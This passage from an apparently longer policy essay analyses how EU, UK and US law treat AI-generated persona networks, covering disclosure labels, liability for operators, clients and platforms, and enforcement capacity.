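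Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 after Romania annulled a presidential election over suspected foreign manipulation. A year later it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. No platform appears to have been fined for failing to contain a persona network. Such a case is hard to prove because a regulator has to show that the platform's precautions were inadequate, and even good precautions miss some networks.

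British law instead punishes the people behind a campaign. The National Security Act 2023 made foreign interference a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that they were acting for a foreign power. They also have to prove that the conduct was itself a crime, was coercive or involved a misrepresentation, and that the defendant intended a certain effect, such as interfering in how people take part in politics, or was reckless about it.

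Misrepresentation includes giving a false identity and presenting true facts in a misleading way. The offence therefore closely fits a network of invented voters, even if everything they post is true, but it doesn't cover an openly identified embassy that argues its case. Most operators are abroad, however, and nobody appears to have been convicted of it for running personas. Some of the first people charged with it, in May 2024, were accused of forcing their way into a home. Britain used sanctions against Russia's Doppelganger campaign. Sanctions require no trial, but they mainly hurt firms that need foreign banks or suppliers.

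### One network with three clients

Suppose a Belgian firm runs 200 personas with realistic faces on a large platform. It built the software around an open-weight model, and nobody approves the posts. Readers live in the EU, Britain and California. The firm works first for a shoe company and then for Belgium's health ministry, which wants more people to get flu vaccinations. Its last client is a donor who secretly pays it to help a party win an election.

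| Law | Shoe company | Health ministry | Party's hidden donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Replies must disclose AI; faces need labels; most advertising text doesn't | Replies must disclose AI; faces and health text need labels | Replies must disclose AI; faces and political text need labels |
| California's bot law | Applies if the posts deceive buyers | Doesn't apply to free vaccinations | Applies if the posts deceive voters in an election |
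| EU political advertising rules | Don't apply | Exempt neutral official information | Donor's name must appear |
| US foreign-agent law | Exempts commercial work | Doesn't apply to a campaign aimed at the ministry's own citizens | Applies only if the donor is foreign and someone works in the US |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform must consider illegal advertising | Platform must consider effects on public health | Platform must consider effects on elections |
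| UK foreign interference offence | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the donor acts for a foreign power |

The law has the fewest gaps for the shoe campaign because the consumer laws described in the advertising chapter also ban its invented customers. Those laws can apply to the company as well as the firm. But under the AI Act, a company that merely commissions an agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, has no labelling duty. A client can therefore avoid the duty by deliberately not asking about the agency's use of AI.

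The ministry has the most freedom to conceal its role. It sells nothing and supports no candidate, so the sponsorship rules in the table don't require it to name itself. If the firm's employees wrote the posts and sent the replies themselves, much of the AI Act wouldn't apply either. National rules on government spending might still force the ministry to reveal the contract, but probably long after readers had seen the posts.

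How the law treats the donor depends largely on nationality and place. A foreign billionaire who acts alone is not a foreign power under British law. In American elections, the federal rule on sponsor labels covers online advertisements that someone pays to place on someone else's site. The rule may not cover posts that a firm makes from its own free accounts, although the donor may still have to report the spending.

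None of these laws expressly requires an operator to disclose that it runs all 200 accounts, a gap that all three campaigns also exploit. Naming the client on each account would make the common source fairly clear, but an AI label alone would not, as the example of the hundred kettle customers showed.

### Whether mandatory disclosure would be enough

A legislature could close several of these gaps by requiring every persona to carry a label saying that it is artificial and whom it serves. This only works if operators attach the label and readers use it. When they do, the label corrects the false belief that makes a hidden persona wrong, without removing any speech. Readers can judge the message for themselves, honest users of personas lose little, and officials don't have to decide which opinions are true.

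Labels that say whether an AI wrote a message seem to have little effect on how well it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion.

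Other experiments have found some effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. An AI label lowered belief in a headline, but only about a third as much as a label calling it false, and it also lowered belief in true headlines. In the vaccine experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people who knew they were debating an AI changed their minds about half as much as those who thought their partner was human. Participants in an experiment have plenty of time to read a label, but someone scrolling through a feed may not notice it.

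A label works if readers learn from it who is speaking, even if the message then persuades them with good evidence. The weak results are more worrying for personas that work by creating a false majority, because a label on those accounts also has to stop readers from counting each one as a separate person. These experiments tested single messages, so they can't show whether labels would do that.

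Operators who ignore the rule can benefit from it. Suppose a forum has 9,000 human accounts and 1,000 generated personas, so one account in ten is artificial. If 800 of the personas get labels, the other 200 make up about 2% of the 9,200 unlabelled accounts. Readers are right to trust unlabelled accounts more than before, but the 200 personas also gain that trust, and they probably belong to the least honest operators. Pennycook and colleagues observed a similar problem in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), where warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

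A disclosure rule is still useful against people who break it, because an authority only has to prove that the account was artificial and had no label. Without the rule, it might have to prove that a post was false or that it harmed someone. The rule would make it easier to fine a local agency, but not an intelligence service abroad. In *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) similarly argues that Article 50 can improve transparency and accountability but can't deal with the wider threats to European democracy by itself.

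### Anonymous and false speech in the United States

American legislatures have less freedom to require labels, because the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Some of the leaflets claimed to express the views of "concerned parents and tax payers", although she had written them herself. The Court thus protected someone who had presented her own view as a group's. But she was a real resident expressing her own opinion in a few leaflets, which is very different from using 200 invented neighbours to promote a client's message.

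The Constitution also protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that falsity alone does not remove a statement's protection. The government can still punish fraud and deceptive advertising, so it can act more easily against a fake persona that poses as a customer to sell shoes than against one that poses as a voter.

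Rules about money have done better in court. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) freed corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves. In 2020 the Court held that foreign citizens outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. An operator in Moscow therefore can't invoke them, although the operator's American readers may have a right to receive what it publishes.

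It is less clear whether the state may force a bot to identify itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the failed bill, sets out both sides. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that a rule covering even harmless bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee thought both points debatable. Courts usually judge disclosure rules less strictly than bans, and the bill would have let bots discuss anything. The committee also suggested that the output of a largely autonomous model is only loosely connected to any human's speech.

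By that reasoning, a persona network operator who carefully directs what each persona argues has a stronger claim that the posts are protected speech than one who lets the software decide. The committee admitted that the bill could affect free-speech rights where someone had closely tailored a bot to their own message, and proposed exempting bots with human oversight. Under that exemption, a political operator could avoid the rule by having an employee approve the posts.

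Laws against election deepfakes have fared poorly in court. In 2024 California passed one law banning certain deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block or label some of it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X later joined the case. A federal judge suspended most of the ban that October. In August 2025 the judge struck down the ban for violating free speech, and the platform law for conflicting with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what users post. Minnesota's similar ban survived an early challenge in January 2025 on procedural grounds.

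These rulings don't settle whether bot disclosure rules would survive in court. The California ban depended on what a video showed and whether officials thought it deceptive, whereas a bot disclosure rule can apply equally to every opinion. Deepfake laws also wouldn't cover most persona networks, because their invented people usually give opinions in text and don't imitate a real candidate.

### Who should be liable

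The operator should be liable first, because it creates the personas, knows they are false and can stop at any time. But making only the operator liable gives clients a reason to hire a small firm and ask few questions. Suppose the agency with a turnover of €1 million has a one in ten chance of receiving the maximum fine of €30,000. Its expected fine is €3,000, less than half of what one client on Doublespeed's most expensive plan paid in a month. If the AI Act also treated a client with a turnover of €500 million as a professional user, that client would risk a fine of up to €15 million.

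Some clients are deceived, and making all of them liable would punish a shop whose agency had secretly invented customers. The American rule on fake testimonials handles this fairly well by holding clients liable only if they knew or should have known. A client whose contract promises thousands of posts a month from "ordinary users" should ask who those users are. The same test could apply to political parties, donors and ministries, provided that operators have to keep records of their clients' identities.

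AI providers should not be liable for every deceptive post made with their models. Such liability would force them to monitor customers more closely and refuse many honest requests, while covert operators moved to open-weight models. It is reasonable to expect a provider to act once it has good evidence of a covert network, and to preserve that evidence for investigators. But a provider that sells a complete service for running hidden personas should have the same liability as an operator.

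A platform can reduce harm on a larger scale than anyone else, but liability for each persona it missed would push it to delete doubtful accounts, including those of real people. The Digital Services Act avoids this by judging the platform's precautions as a whole. American law leaves platforms more discretion, but Section 230 probably wouldn't protect a platform that wrote and published posts through its own personas, because the platform would be the speaker.

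### Who is left to enforce the law

The United States has closed or cut many of the units that used to trace foreign campaigns. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to bring criminal cases under the foreign-agent law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The federal cybersecurity agency put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to dismantle a centre that coordinated work on foreign influence.

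Officials defended the cuts as a way to save money and stop the government from censoring Americans. The worry about censorship is reasonable, because a platform may take an FBI request as an order, and officials can mistake a citizen's opinion for a foreign one. But the government could have banned requests to remove lawful posts and kept the investigators, who can find out who pays for a network without anyone having to delete a post.

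The foreign-agent law still requires registration, and the Justice Department can still bring civil cases, but an operator who conceals a foreign client now has less reason to fear prison. The public may also wait longer for reliable warnings. In October 2024, federal agencies took about a day to announce that Russians had made a video that appeared to show someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. Responding that quickly requires people who already follow the networks and can combine intelligence with leads from companies. Some of this ability remains, since US intelligence agencies helped trace the agent-run networks that The New York Times described in September 2026. California's prosecutors can enforce the bot law without Washington's help, but they have no foreign intelligence service to identify who is behind an account.

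In Europe, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide the work of enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms. An operator like the Belgian firm, which built its software around another company's model, would answer to a national authority. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact for this work.
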